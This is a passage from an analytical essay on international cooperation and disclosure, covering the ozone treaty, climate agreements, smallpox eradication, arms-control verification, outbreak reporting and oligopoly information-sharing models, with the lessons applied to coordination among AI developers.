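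Countries have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, but those already in the air take decades to disappear. The World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that their levels over Antarctica have fallen by about a third since 2000, relative to the levels before the hole appeared. If current policies continue, the ozone layer should return to its 1980 state by around 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere.

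The size of the ozone hole in any one year is a poor guide to progress. WMO (2026) ranks the 2025 hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. The 2026 hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring, and NOAA (2026), the US government's ocean and weather agency, attributes its size to unusual winds around the South Pole. It averaged 25 million square kilometres, but one of the scientists involved estimated that it could have been about 3.5 million larger if ozone-depleting chemicals were still at their 2000 levels.

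The treaty has also had some trouble with evasion and loopholes. In the 2010s, scientists discovered from air samples that somebody was producing a banned CFC again. They traced much of it to eastern China, and the emissions then fell. A legal exemption for ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as raw material may do more lasting damage. Negotiators allowed it because they expected only about 0.5% of the chemicals to escape and production to decline. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) describes new research that puts the figure at about 3.6% and finds that this use grew by 163% between 2000 and 2024. At current rates, these emissions could delay the ozone layer's recovery by about seven years.

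At their November 2026 meeting, the members also discussed a gas called HFC-23, because scientists observe more of it in the air than countries' reports can explain. They encouraged one another to share measurements voluntarily, but even after nearly 40 years of making cuts together under this treaty, they couldn't agree on arrangements for new monitoring stations.

### Kyoto and Paris

Under the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, industrialised countries promised to bring their greenhouse gas emissions to an average of about 5% below 1990 levels from 2008 to 2012. Developing countries, including China, had no targets. The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it. A country that missed its target was supposed to make up the shortfall in the next period, plus a further 30%. But each country had to consent to its next target, so it could insist on an easy one or leave. Canada, whose emissions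 were far above its target, announced in 2011 that it was leaving, and faced no penalty. Japan and Russia refused targets for the second period. The amendment that set those targets entered into force on 31 December 2020, the day the period ended.

All 36 countries that took part fully in the Kyoto Protocol's first period complied, nine of them by buying emissions credits from elsewhere. Much of the reduction in emissions came from the collapse of heavy industry in the former Soviet bloc, which was well under way before the Kyoto talks. This is roughly the result Barrett's model of self-enforcing agreements predicts: members keep their commitments, but those commitments achieve very little.

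Almost every country joined the 2015 Paris Agreement, which lets each country choose its own target and has no penalty for missing it. The United States left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and, according to *How the Montreal Protocol Saved the World*, left again on 27 January 2026. Global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels rose from about 24 billion tonnes in 1997 to more than 35 billion in 2015 and about 38 billion in 2025.

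Emissions have grown more slowly since the Paris Agreement was adopted in 2015, and forecasts of warming have fallen from well over 3°C to a little under it. Cheap solar panels and batteries explain much of this. It's hard to say how much climate treaties contributed. After adjusting for the reasons countries join and the path their emissions were already on, researchers can't distinguish any effect of membership from chance. But comparing members with non-members misses benefits that reach both. Germany's early solar subsidies, for example, helped make panels cheaper for countries inside and outside climate treaties.

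Governments now have trouble agreeing even on when to publish climate science. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) reports that governments meeting in Ethiopia in October 2026 failed for the sixth time in a row to agree on a timeline for the next reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate research. Earlier disputes were about whether the reports should be ready for the 2028 review of countries' progress under the Paris Agreement. Shared knowledge may cost little to publish, but some governments have reason to care about when it is published.

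The main difference from Montreal is the cost. CFCs were a sideline for their makers, but coal, oil and gas are nearly the whole business of the companies that sell them, and most economies run on them. In 2024 rich countries set a goal of raising $300 billion a year for poorer ones by 2035, more than a thousand times what the ozone fund will have available each year. Trade restrictions are also much harder to design, because almost all traded goods take fossil fuel to make or move. The European Union has come closest with a carbon charge on imports, which began to apply fully in 2026 but covers only a few goods, such as steel and cement.

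Countries have had more success with one group of greenhouse gases, the hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced CFCs in many refrigerators and air conditioners. HFCs don't deplete ozone, but they warm the climate strongly, and in 2016 their consumption was growing by 10–15% a year. That year, the members of the Montreal Protocol agreed in Kigali, Rwanda, to cut HFCs by 80–85% over the next two to three decades. The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that 175 of the protocol's 198 parties have ratified the amendment, that almost all have met their first targets, and that world production and consumption peaked in 2023. The deepest cuts are still to come, so it is too early to call this a complete success. But the results so far suggest that climate treaties aren't bound to fail, and that Kyoto's difficulties came from the cost of replacing fossil fuels and the lack of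 any way to penalise countries outside the treaty.

### Smallpox

Smallpox was still killing about two million people a year in 1967, when the World Health Organization stepped up its campaign against it. Eradication was a weakest-link good, but the biology was unusually favourable. The disease had no animal host, its rash made cases easy to spot, and a cheap vaccine that tolerated heat gave years of protection. Health workers didn't have to vaccinate everyone, because they could find each outbreak and vaccinate the people around it.

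The campaign to eradicate smallpox cost about $300 million, roughly a third of which came from abroad, and has saved the world more than $1 billion a year. The United States alone had been spending about $150 million a year to protect itself from a disease that no longer circulated there, so two years' savings could have paid for the whole campaign. Yet in 1966 the World Health Assembly, in which all member countries vote, approved the campaign's first budget of $2.4 million by only two votes. Even with returns this large, there was a real risk that countries would leave the funding to others. The Soviet Union and the United States supplied most of the donated vaccine, despite the Cold War.

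Some of the last countries with smallpox needed persuading. Ethiopia's health ministry cared more about malaria, and officials in Somalia at first concealed cases. But donors paid much of the cost, so the remaining problem was coordination. The campaign succeeded through money and persistence, without needing penalties. A hospital cook in Somalia caught the last natural case in October 1977.

In 1978 the smallpox virus escaped from a laboratory in Birmingham, England, and killed a medical photographer. Governments then confined the known stocks to two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia. The World Health Assembly planned to have these stocks destroyed in the 1990s but has repeatedly postponed it. Keeping the world free of smallpox has therefore become a mutual restraint good, which depends on restraint by those two countries and by anyone able to rebuild the virus from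 its published genetic sequence.

Smallpox is the only human disease that countries have eradicated. A campaign to eradicate polio by 2000 began in 1988 and was still going in 2025. Many people who carry polio have no symptoms, so health workers can't trace outbreaks as they did with smallpox, and the last infected areas have included war zones.

### A common time

In 1884 delegates from 25 countries met in Washington to choose one meridian from which to measure longitude and time. Twenty-two voted for Greenwich, which about 70% of the world's shipping already used on its charts. France, which had wanted a neutral line, abstained. The vote was not binding, and countries changed over one at a time in the following decades, as railways and telegraphs made differing local times increasingly inconvenient. The French parliament held out until 1911, when it adopted Greenwich time without naming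 it, defining the country's legal time as Paris time less nine minutes and 21 seconds.

According to Barrett's table, a non-binding resolution may be enough to establish a common standard. Nobody had to penalise France to establish a common meridian, because the countries meeting in Washington disagreed only about whose meridian to use and who would have to change.

### Are the failures over-remembered?

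These cases differ most clearly in what happened to a country that stayed out.

| Shared good | Cost of taking part | Cost of staying out |
|---|---|---|
| Ozone layer | Modest, once substitutes existed | Lost trade, and no help from the fund |
| Smallpox eradication | Small, with donors' help | Continued disease and vaccination |
| Common time | A one-off change of clocks and charts | Confusion in trade and travel |
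| Stable climate | High, across the whole economy | Almost nothing, since outsiders benefit anyway |

In the first three cases, joining was worthwhile for most countries once enough others had joined. This was true from the start, or nearly so, for smallpox and time. For ozone, negotiators had to make it true with trade rules and money. They turned something like a prisoner's dilemma into something like a stag hunt, which the negotiators at Kyoto and Paris never managed to do.

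Other accounts put more weight on the people involved. Kalfagianni and Young (2022), in *The politics of multilateral environmental agreements lessons from 20 years of INEA*, reviewed 147 articles from one journal and concluded that success depends on factors including credible leadership, attention to implementation and tools other than formal rules. Leadership surely helped on ozone. But the United States led on CFCs and then never ratified Kyoto and has left Paris twice. The difference in costs explains this better than a difference in diplomatic skill.

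A few famous failures may have given international cooperation a worse name than it deserves. Countries cooperate almost all the time if one simply counts agreements. International post, telephone codes, radio frequencies and air traffic control work so well that hardly anyone thinks of them as achievements. Hoffman's team could analyse only 53 of more than 250,000 treaties, and researchers probably prefer to study the controversial ones.

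But a count gives an agreement on postal charges the same weight as one on the climate. Many of the quiet successes also require little beyond what members would gladly do as long as others did it too. And lists of treaties, like studies of their effects, leave out the shared goods for which countries never managed to agree on a treaty. For example, talks on a treaty against plastic pollution collapsed in August 2025, for the second time. Utrecht University's *Global environmental treaties are paralysed* presents this as part of a wider pattern that the researchers Rak Kim and Peter Bridgewater call "institutional paralysis", in which countries hold many meetings and achieve little. The fame of the Montreal Protocol can also make success look more common than it is, since people cite it so often partly because there are so few others like it.

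The claim that most shared goods are hard to provide fits the record well for goods that are expensive to provide and that outsiders can enjoy without contributing. It would be wrong about common standards, and too pessimistic about goods that benefit one country enough for it to act alone. The "most" can't be a literal count, because nobody has a full list of shared goods.

Limiting the speed of AI development looks more like cutting carbon emissions than phasing out CFCs, because it requires sacrifice and a developer that stays out of the agreement may even gain. No product can replace a fast pace the way new refrigerants replaced CFCs. To copy the Montreal Protocol, developers would need something valuable that they could withhold from outsiders. But chip makers and governments control the supply of chips, and customers decide whose products to use. Developers do control their own safety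 findings, but withholding those from a reckless rival would put everyone at greater risk, so the threat isn't very believable.

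## What happened when countries had to disclose what they were doing?

AI developers that agreed to slow down would each want proof that the others were slowing down too, just as governments do when they agree to limit their weapons. But providing proof usually requires letting an adversary inspect you, and the adversary may learn something that would help it win a war. The political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this is the main reason countries so seldom agree to limit their arms.

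### What else the inspectors see

An arms race is expensive, and both sides would be better off agreeing on the outcome without paying for the weapons. Coe and Vaynman find that fear of cheating, the usual explanation, does not fully explain why they fail to agree, because a country can prove its honesty by opening its factories and bases to inspectors.

Coe and Vaynman's model has one country that might arm secretly and a rival that watches it. The rival rewards restraint with concessions and withdraws them if it discovers a breach. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agreement saves the two countries 10 in total and that the rival offers all of it as the reward. In any one period, a secret attempt to arm costs 1 and has a 10% chance of success, and success is worth 65 more than punishment. The expected gain from an attempt is therefore 0.1 × 65 − 1 = 5.5. But the country loses the reward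 if it succeeds, because everyone then sees the new weapons, or if it fails and the rival detects the attempt. If the rival detects a failed attempt with probability *t*, the expected loss is 10 × (0.1 + 0.9*t*). This reaches 5.5 when *t* is 50%, so the agreement needs enough monitoring to detect at least half of failed attempts. Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement.

In the model, if spies and satellites already detect half of all attempts to arm, the countries can make an agreement without inspections. If they detect only 30%, the country that might arm has to let inspectors in. If inspectors learn only whether the country is arming, some level of inspection would always make an agreement possible, however tempting it was to cheat. This is because, with perfect monitoring, the rival would know of a breach immediately and could respond just as it would have without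 an agreement.

Real inspectors also notice where the air defences are weak and how little ammunition is in the depots. With enough access, the rival would gain more by attacking, or by building weapons to exploit what it had learned, than by keeping the agreement. This sets an upper limit on monitoring, called the security requirement. If the agreement needs at least 50% monitoring and the limit is 70%, any level in between works. If the limit is 40%, no level works, and the countries arm even though both would prefer an agreement.

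Iraq is Coe and Vaynman's clearest example. After the Gulf War of 1991, Iraq had to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes and admit inspectors. It had suspended the programmes by 1996 but continued to obstruct inspections, mostly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the Special Security Office. That office was responsible for both hiding the weapons programmes and protecting Saddam, and the United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003. Coe and Vaynman conclude that there would have been no war without the trade-off between transparency and security. That goes further than the evidence, since Washington had other reasons for wanting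 Saddam gone, but it is hard to explain otherwise why Iraq obstructed inspections mostly at those sites.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited their battleships but not their armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so the naval treaties needed no inspections. Aircraft factories could switch quickly from civilian to military work, and only inspectors could have told which they were doing. Britain refused to admit inspectors because they would have found how low its stocks of war material had fallen. One minister worried about revealing the "bareness of the cupboard". Such a discovery might have led France to doubt Britain's promise to defend it.

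Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races they studied account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. That share makes these cases important, but it doesn't measure how much of the spending the trade-off caused, and other explanations remain. Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, blames opposed political aims: the United States wants stability, and its rivals want to upset an order that favours the United States. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, points out that adversaries must want to negotiate before verification matters. Coe and Vaynman's model allows for hostile aims, because even enemies can save money by agreeing to the result they expect from an arms race without running it. But they must have similar expectations of who would win, and in 1946 the two sides did not.

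### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs, and some of its officials proposed giving them up. A State Department committee suggested that an international authority should own the world's uranium and run all the plants that could make material for bombs. The authority would spread these plants among several countries, so that no country would have all of them if the arrangement collapsed.

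President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present a plan at the United Nations. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes how Baruch changed the committee's proposal by insisting on swift punishment for violators, which no country could veto, and on a survey of Soviet resources as the first step. The United States would reveal nothing comparable at that stage and could back out once it had seen the results. Henry Wallace, the US commerce secretary, complained that the Soviet Union had only two cards, its uranium reserves and the state of its research, and that under the plan it would have to show both before the Americans decided whether to continue.

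The Soviet Union replied by proposing that countries destroy all atomic bombs within three months of a treaty taking effect, and punish violators under their own laws. Only the United States had atomic bombs at the time. In December 1946, ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for a report containing Baruch's proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* explains that the Soviet veto in the Security Council then prevented the plan's adoption.

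A fairer sequence probably wouldn't have saved the plan, though it might have made the plan harder to refuse. In August 1945 Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb. Forty years later Andrei Gromyko, who had negotiated for the Soviet side, said he was certain that Stalin would not have given it up. According to OSTI, the US Energy Department's scientific information office, another Soviet diplomat privately told one of Baruch's aides that his country wanted no "interference or control from the outside". The Soviet delegation did propose international inspection bodies in late 1946, but only after one of its scientific advisers had warned that it looked opposed to verification altogether.

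Many American officials thought they had little to fear from a race. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, believed that the Soviet Union had only poor uranium and lacked the industry to use it quickly. The Soviet bomb test in August 1949 surprised most American planners. Zaidi and Dafoe say the Baruch Plan had more than enough reasons to fail, and they find it hard to imagine any monitoring that would have satisfied the Americans without seeming a mortal threat to Stalin. So the trade-off was real, but the plan's failure is weak evidence that the trade-off was decisive.

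The same period also shows how hard it is to judge what a disclosure gives away. In August 1945 the US government published the Smyth Report, a partly technical account of the bomb project. Groves supported publication because he wanted to justify the expense and make clear what people were allowed to discuss. He thought the report would be of little use to the Soviet Union, but the Soviet secret police had it translated and printed 30,000 copies. The first edition mentioned the unexpected poisoning of the reactors that made plutonium, and Groves removed the passage from the second. Soviet officials compared the two editions and noticed the cut. An AI developer that publishes its safety work but leaves out one section similarly risks drawing attention to what it left out.

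### Counting missiles from above

In 1964 the United States proposed that both superpowers freeze their numbers of missiles and bombers, with inspectors to check. The Soviet Union refused to admit inspectors, and American officials privately didn't want Soviet inspectors in their own factories either. Eight years later, the two countries signed a similar agreement, SALT I, without inspections, because satellites could now photograph missile silos. They also promised not to interfere with each other's satellites or deliberately hide what the satellites were meant to record.

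The two countries could count silos and submarines by satellite but not the missiles inside, so SALT I limited launchers. It left both countries free to put several warheads on each missile, which they did. Limiting what is easiest to see tends to push competition into areas that are harder to monitor. For example, if AI developers agreed to limit the size of their data centres, they could put more effort into getting better models out of the same number of chips.

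Satellites alone could not monitor the medium-range missiles that both sides had aimed at targets in and around Europe, because crews could move them at night. The United States first demanded inspections at any time and in any place. Officials nicknamed this the "Fruit Loops" proposal because it would have let Soviet inspectors visit a breakfast cereal factory. The United States then considered what else Soviet inspectors might see under the same rule, including stealth technology and advanced radar.

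Negotiators of the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty found a way to limit what inspections revealed. One Soviet factory made both the SS-20 missile, which the treaty would ban, and the SS-25, which it would allow. The two looked much alike, but their second stages had different dimensions. American engineers designed a scanner for the factory gate that could measure the second stage through the missile's canister, so inspectors could identify a banned missile without learning how the permitted one worked. Soviet leaders had also come to suspect that their generals opposed inspections mainly because disorganisation in the army embarrassed them. Under the treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed almost 2,700 missiles. Inspections ended in 2001. The United States later accused Russia of developing a banned missile, and left the treaty in 2019.

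New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, used the same principle. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads on no more than 700 missiles and bombers. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, an inspector could choose a missile at short notice and count its warheads, which the host country kept covered to protect their design. In the treaty's first year, each side made all 18 inspections it was allowed. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the two sides also exchanged 1,800 notifications that year, for example when a heavy bomber left its home country for more than a day.

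Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of Covid-19 and never resumed. Three years later Russia suspended its participation. According to TASS, the Russian state news agency, Russia was responding to American demands for inspections when it couldn't carry out its own in the United States. An article from the Russian International Affairs Council adds that Russia finally acted because it had to report where its bombers were while Ukraine was striking their bases with apparent help from American intelligence. Both accounts are Russian, and the suspension also served to put pressure on Washington. Still, they illustrate the trade-off well, because disclosing a bomber's location was harmless in 2011 but could help someone destroy the bomber by 2023.

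Both countries said they would keep to the limits anyway, and they agreed in June 2023 to go on notifying each other of missile launches and major exercises. Even so, the Americans became less sure of what Russia was doing. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* quotes a US government assessment that Russia may have slightly exceeded the warhead limit during parts of 2024. Satellites presumably ruled out a large build-up, but without inspectors the United States couldn't tell whether a particular missile carried one extra warhead.

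New START expired on 5 February 2026. Russia had offered to observe the treaty's main limits for another year without verification, but Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026) reports that President Trump declined and said he wanted talks that included China. No treaty now limits the two largest nuclear arsenals or requires the daily exchange of data about them, though a separate 1988 agreement on announcing missile launches didn't expire with New START. In November 2026 the American, Russian and Chinese presidents met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) found no steps towards limits in their statement, and Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) noted that the statement set no timetable. AP's *Trump,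 Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) points out that China has less reason to accept limits because it has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each.

The world's stock of nuclear warheads fell from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to roughly 12,000, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which credits a series of treaties with making the reductions easier. The end of the Cold War surely mattered more. Verification let two governments that already wanted fewer weapons reduce their arsenals together, but it couldn't keep them cooperating once relations collapsed.

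### Biological weapons and the problem of the small laboratory

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans a whole class of weapons but has no inspections. Governments accepted a ban without inspections partly because they thought the weapons had little military value. The United States had abandoned its programme in 1969.

The Soviet Union helped to write the Biological Weapons Convention and then greatly expanded its own weapons programme. Within about two years of signing, it created Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes. The whole programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists believed them. Satellites could photograph the buildings but couldn't show whether the people inside were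 making vaccines or weapons. Western governments learned the programme's true scale only after a senior Biopreparat scientist defected to Britain in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

From 1987, members were supposed to file yearly declarations about their high-security laboratories, unusual outbreaks and, later, their defence research. About 70 of some 165 members did so in a typical year in the early 2010s, and roughly 100 of 185 did in 2023. Some governments have no relevant laboratories and perhaps see no point in filling in the forms. Nobody checks these voluntary declarations, so a false one is almost as easy to file as a true one. The Soviet Union filed declarations while hiding Biopreparat.

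Members of the Biological Weapons Convention spent six years negotiating a protocol that would have added mandatory declarations and visits to laboratories. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft. It argued that visits would rarely catch cheating, because a weapons programme can look like vaccine research, and that they would expose American defence research and companies' trade secrets. Drug companies also worried about their trade secrets, because a firm's most valuable possession might be a strain of microbe that an inspector could carry away on a swab. Russian officials had visited Pfizer plants in 1994 under a separate arrangement between Russia, Britain and the United States, and the visits did not make the industry more willing to accept inspections.

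Chemical companies have commercial secrets too, so secrecy can't be the whole explanation. The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997 with the support of the American chemical industry. Its inspectors have visited factories thousands of times, and they negotiate with each plant over what they may see. Members finished destroying their declared stockpiles in 2023. Chemical weapons programmes are easier to inspect than biological ones because a useful chemical arsenal requires many tonnes of material. A biologist can destroy a culture before inspectors arrive and grow a new one later from a frozen vial.

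A software laboratory resembles the biological case more than the chemical one. Its staff use the same computers for safety research and for building a more capable model, so a visitor would learn little by looking at the machines. Staff can copy the most important results onto a small device. As with Biopreparat, outsiders may find out what is happening only when an employee talks.

AI development differs from the Soviet programme in several ways. Training a frontier model takes huge amounts of electricity and specialised chips, so outsiders can at least see that a large data centre exists. Advanced AI research is legal, whereas the Soviet programme broke an absolute ban, and AI developers would mostly need to disclose how far they had got. An assessor can also test what a model does without receiving a copy of it, which would be a little like using the scanner at the missile factory, although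 a model's danger is much harder to measure than a rocket's diameter.

### Outbreaks and the price of honesty

Countries that report a new disease give everyone else time to prepare. The benefit far outweighs the effort of sending the message, but countries often report late. The first known cases of SARS appeared in Guangdong, in southern China, in November 2002. China didn't officially report the outbreak to the World Health Organization until February 2003. Later that month, an infected doctor from Guangdong stayed at a hotel in Hong Kong, and other guests carried the virus to Vietnam, Singapore and Canada. In April, after a military doctor revealed that Beijing's hospitals were hiding patients, the city's official case count rose from 37 to 339. SARS infected about 8,100 people and killed 774 of them.

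Fear of losing trade and visitors is one good reason for countries to delay reporting an outbreak. Peru reported a cholera epidemic in 1991 and lost at least $700 million in exports and tourism. India lost well over $1 billion after it reported plague in 1994. Other governments' reactions harmed both countries more than could be justified on health grounds.

Suppose a country that reports an outbreak immediately loses 10 in trade. If it stays silent, it loses nothing when the outbreak dies out unnoticed and 15 when others find out. It does better by reporting only if the chance of discovery is more than two-thirds. If other countries react more calmly to reports, so that reporting costs only 6, it does better by reporting when the chance is above 40%. These numbers are invented and leave out the lives that early help could save at home, which are often the best reason to report. They show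 that countries have more reason to be honest when outbreaks are harder to hide or when reporting them costs less trade.

Before WHO's members revised the International Health Regulations in 2005, the rules covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever. The revised rules require a government to notify WHO within 24 hours of judging that an event might be an international emergency, whatever its cause. WHO can also act on news reports, doctors' messages and other unofficial sources, and can ask the government to explain. Countries are supposed to avoid unnecessary restrictions on travel and trade, and to justify any that go beyond WHO's advice. The regulations set no penalty for failing to notify WHO or for imposing unjustified restrictions.

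The first part has worked better than the second. WHO picked up reports of an unusual pneumonia in Wuhan from public sources on the last day of 2019, and China then had to respond. But Chinese laboratories had sequenced the virus days before a team in Shanghai released a genome on 11 January without official permission. The authorities closed that team's laboratory the next day. Secrecy had become harder to maintain, but a delay of several days was still possible at a time when days mattered a great deal.

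Countries have continued to punish others for reporting outbreaks honestly. During the 2014 Ebola epidemic, about a quarter of WHO's members imposed restrictions that went beyond its advice. In November 2021 scientists in southern Africa identified the omicron variant of the Covid-19 virus, and South Africa reported it promptly. Within days, dozens of countries had banned travellers from the region. Dutch laboratories then found omicron in samples taken before South Africa's announcement. The bans fell on the countries that had looked hardest for new variants, which were not necessarily the ones where omicron was spreading most.

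Refraining from such bans is a collective action problem too. A government that closes its border reassures its own voters immediately, but if the next country with an outbreak reports more slowly as a result, every country is at greater risk. Customers and regulators could similarly penalize AI developers that disclose problems. Anthropic found its three break-ins because it searched its own records. A company that never searched would have had nothing to report, and might have looked safer.

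### Who profits from what a country shares

Indonesia objected to disclosure for a different reason. By early 2007 it had more human deaths from H5N1 bird flu than any other country, and it had been sending virus samples to the WHO's laboratory network for free. Its government then learned that an Australian company had used an Indonesian strain to develop a vaccine that Indonesia probably could not have afforded in a pandemic. The government stopped sending samples and claimed ownership of viruses found on its territory.

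Scientists abroad called this reckless, since it weakened the search for dangerous mutations that would threaten Indonesians too. But unlike most providers of a public good, Indonesia could withhold its contribution until it got better terms. In 2011 WHO's members agreed on a framework for pandemic flu. Companies that use the network now pay half of its running costs, about $28 million a year, and makers of vaccines and drugs promise WHO a share of their products in a pandemic.

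The framework covers only influenza. In May 2025 the World Health Assembly adopted a Pandemic Agreement to extend the same bargain to other diseases. Countries would share pathogens and their genetic sequences quickly. In a pandemic, participating manufacturers would make 20% of their vaccines, tests and treatments available to WHO, at least half of that as a donation. Even after a pandemic that killed millions, governments that agreed on the principle of sharing found the details so contentious that they left them to an annex, which they aimed to finish by May 2026. Poorer countries wanted binding contracts with everyone who uses the data, while countries with large drug industries worried that such contracts would slow research. The agreement can't open for signature until the Assembly has adopted the annex, and it then needs 60 ratifications to take effect.

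Scientists have been more willing to share data when the terms protect their interests. GISAID, a virus sequence database launched in 2008, requires users to identify themselves and credit whoever supplied the data. It received millions of Covid-19 sequences, although researchers have complained about how its managers decide who gets access. Some AI developers may also be more willing to share safety findings if they get credit and receive other companies' findings in return.

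### The conditions under which disclosure held

Coe and Vaynman suggest that the trade-off should ease with better sensing from a distance, generally open societies, or a neutral monitor that reports only whether a country is complying. Of these, sensing has the strongest record. Battleships and missile silos were easy to see, so governments lost little by agreeing to limits on them. Similarly, the internet made it likely that WHO would hear of outbreaks even if governments didn't report them.

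Openness helps mainly when both sides are open. The Soviet Union could learn a great deal about the United States from newspapers and congressional hearings, so it needed inspections less than the United States did and had more to lose from them. An AI developer that publishes a lot will be in the same position as the United States was if its rivals publish little.

A neutral monitor works only while the country it inspects believes in its neutrality. The International Atomic Energy Agency regularly checks civilian nuclear material in most countries, with little controversy. The inspectors in Iraq lost this trust when American spies joined them. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites, and Iran suspended cooperation with the agency. Iranian officials accused the agency of having prepared the way for the attack, which it denied. Under the 2015 agreement limiting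 its nuclear programme, Iran had given inspectors wide access to its reactors and centrifuge plants but much less to its military bases. Coe and Vaynman defend that gap, arguing that Iran would probably have refused an agreement without it.

In the weapons treaties with successful inspections, inspectors had to answer only narrow questions. A scanner used under the INF Treaty showed whether a missile leaving the factory was of the banned type, and New START inspectors could count warheads without seeing them. These methods took engineers years to design and governments years to accept. They also suited limits on objects that inspectors could count or measure. Nobody has an equally simple way to measure a biologist's intentions or the capabilities of an unreleased AI model.

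Information about an outbreak is usually easy to share, and the consequences for the country that shares it matter more. Countries have shared most reliably when they expected help or a fair return, and when others were likely to find out anyway.

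## When do competing companies share information with one another?

When a company shares information with its rivals, it changes how they compete with it, which can help or hurt the company. In the 1980s, economists worked out when to expect each result. Their models cover only how much the rivals then produce or what price they charge, and leave out other effects such as embarrassment and lawsuits.

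### Telling rivals about yourself and about the market

Two firms, A and B, sell identical products, and each chooses its output without seeing the other's choice. The price is 24 minus their combined output, and each unit costs 3 to make. Each firm produces 7 units, sells them for 10 each and makes a profit of 49.

Now suppose A's unit cost is either 0 or 6, with equal odds. Only A will find out which, and it must decide beforehand whether to tell B. If the cost is 0 and B knows it, B expects A to produce a lot and cuts its own output from 7 to 6. A then earns 81, instead of the 72.25 it would have earned otherwise. If the cost is 6 and B knows it, B raises its output to 8, and A earns 25 instead of 30.25. On average A earns 53 by sharing and 51.25 by keeping quiet. It should share, because B cuts its output when A's cost is low, which is when A sells the most.

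The answer changes if A's private information is about demand. Suppose both firms' costs are 3 again, but the 24 in the price formula is replaced by either 18 or 30, with equal probability, and only A finds out which. If demand is strong and B knows it, B makes 9 units instead of 7, and A earns 81 instead of 100. If demand is weak and B knows it, B makes 5 units instead of 7, and A earns 25 instead of 16. On average, A earns 53 if it shares the information and 58 if it doesn't.

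In *Duopoly information equilibrium* (1984), Xavier Vives proved that when two firms sell substitutes, each does best to conceal what it knows about demand if they compete on quantity, and to share it if they compete on price. In *Information Transmission* (1986), Gal-Or found that both results reverse when the firms are uncertain about each other's costs.

| | Firms compete on quantity | Firms compete on price |
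|---|---|---|
| **Information about common demand** | Conceal | Share |
| **Information about a firm's own costs** | Share | Conceal |

Under price competition, a rival that learns of strong demand charges more, so firm A can too. A rival that learns of A's low costs cuts its price just when A has the most to sell. The results for quantity competition also hold with more than two firms. *Information Sharing in Oligopoly* (Gal-Or, 1985) found that no firm shares what it knows about demand, and *Cournot oligopoly with information sharing* (Li, 1985) found that every firm reveals facts specific to itself.

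These findings seemed to follow no pattern until Raith (1993), in *A general model of information sharing in oligopoly*, fitted nearly all of them into one model. Currarini and Feri, in *Information sharing in oligopoly*, explain the two forces Raith identified. Telling a rival about your circumstances usually helps you, except in price competition with private costs. Telling a rival about its own circumstances helps you if each firm wants to raise its price when the other does, and hurts you if each wants to produce less when the other produces more.

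Firms can also agree to share information only with firms that share theirs. When they compete on quantity and hold different information about common demand, a full exchange raises profits only if their products differ enough. With *n* firms, an extra unit from a rival must lower a firm's price by less than 2/(*n* + 1) times as much as an extra unit of its own does. That limit is two-thirds for two firms and one-third for five. If the products are identical, the two effects are equal, so a full exchange would lower profits. But Currarini and Feri show that two firms selling identical products may still gain by sharing only with each other. If the errors in all the firms' information are related, each partner gets a better idea of what the outsiders believe, while the outsiders learn nothing.

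All this assumes that firms commit in advance and tell the truth. A firm that already knows its costs wants rivals to think they are low, so rivals ignore claims made without proof. If firms can prove their costs, the one with the lowest costs does so, then the next, until rivals can infer that any firm still silent has high costs. Vives points out in a chapter of the Swedish Competition Authority's *The Pros and Cons of Information Sharing* (2006) that this chain of disclosure can fail if rivals can't tell whether a firm has the information. An AI developer could similarly avoid disclosing a bad test result by not admitting that it ran the test.

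### What a developer knows about its unreleased model

A developer with a strong internal model might gain by announcing its test scores, if a rival then gave up on a competing product. In this respect, the scores are like information about a firm's own costs. But rivals use similar chips and methods, so they can also learn from the scores what they could achieve themselves. News that a new training method works is even more useful to them. In Raith's terms, the developer would be teaching its rivals about their own circumstances, as A does when it tells B about demand.

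Whether that hurts depends on how developers compete. They sell access to finished models at posted prices, but they commit to chips and data centres long before they know what rivals will build. Vives makes a similar distinction for petrol stations, which compete on price in the short run and on location and capacity in the long run. An unreleased model mostly affects the long-run decisions. So the closest case is probably common demand with competition on quantity, where firms conceal their information. The fit is loose because the economic models leave out investors whom firms want to impress and races in which a rival might respond to bad news by taking more risks.

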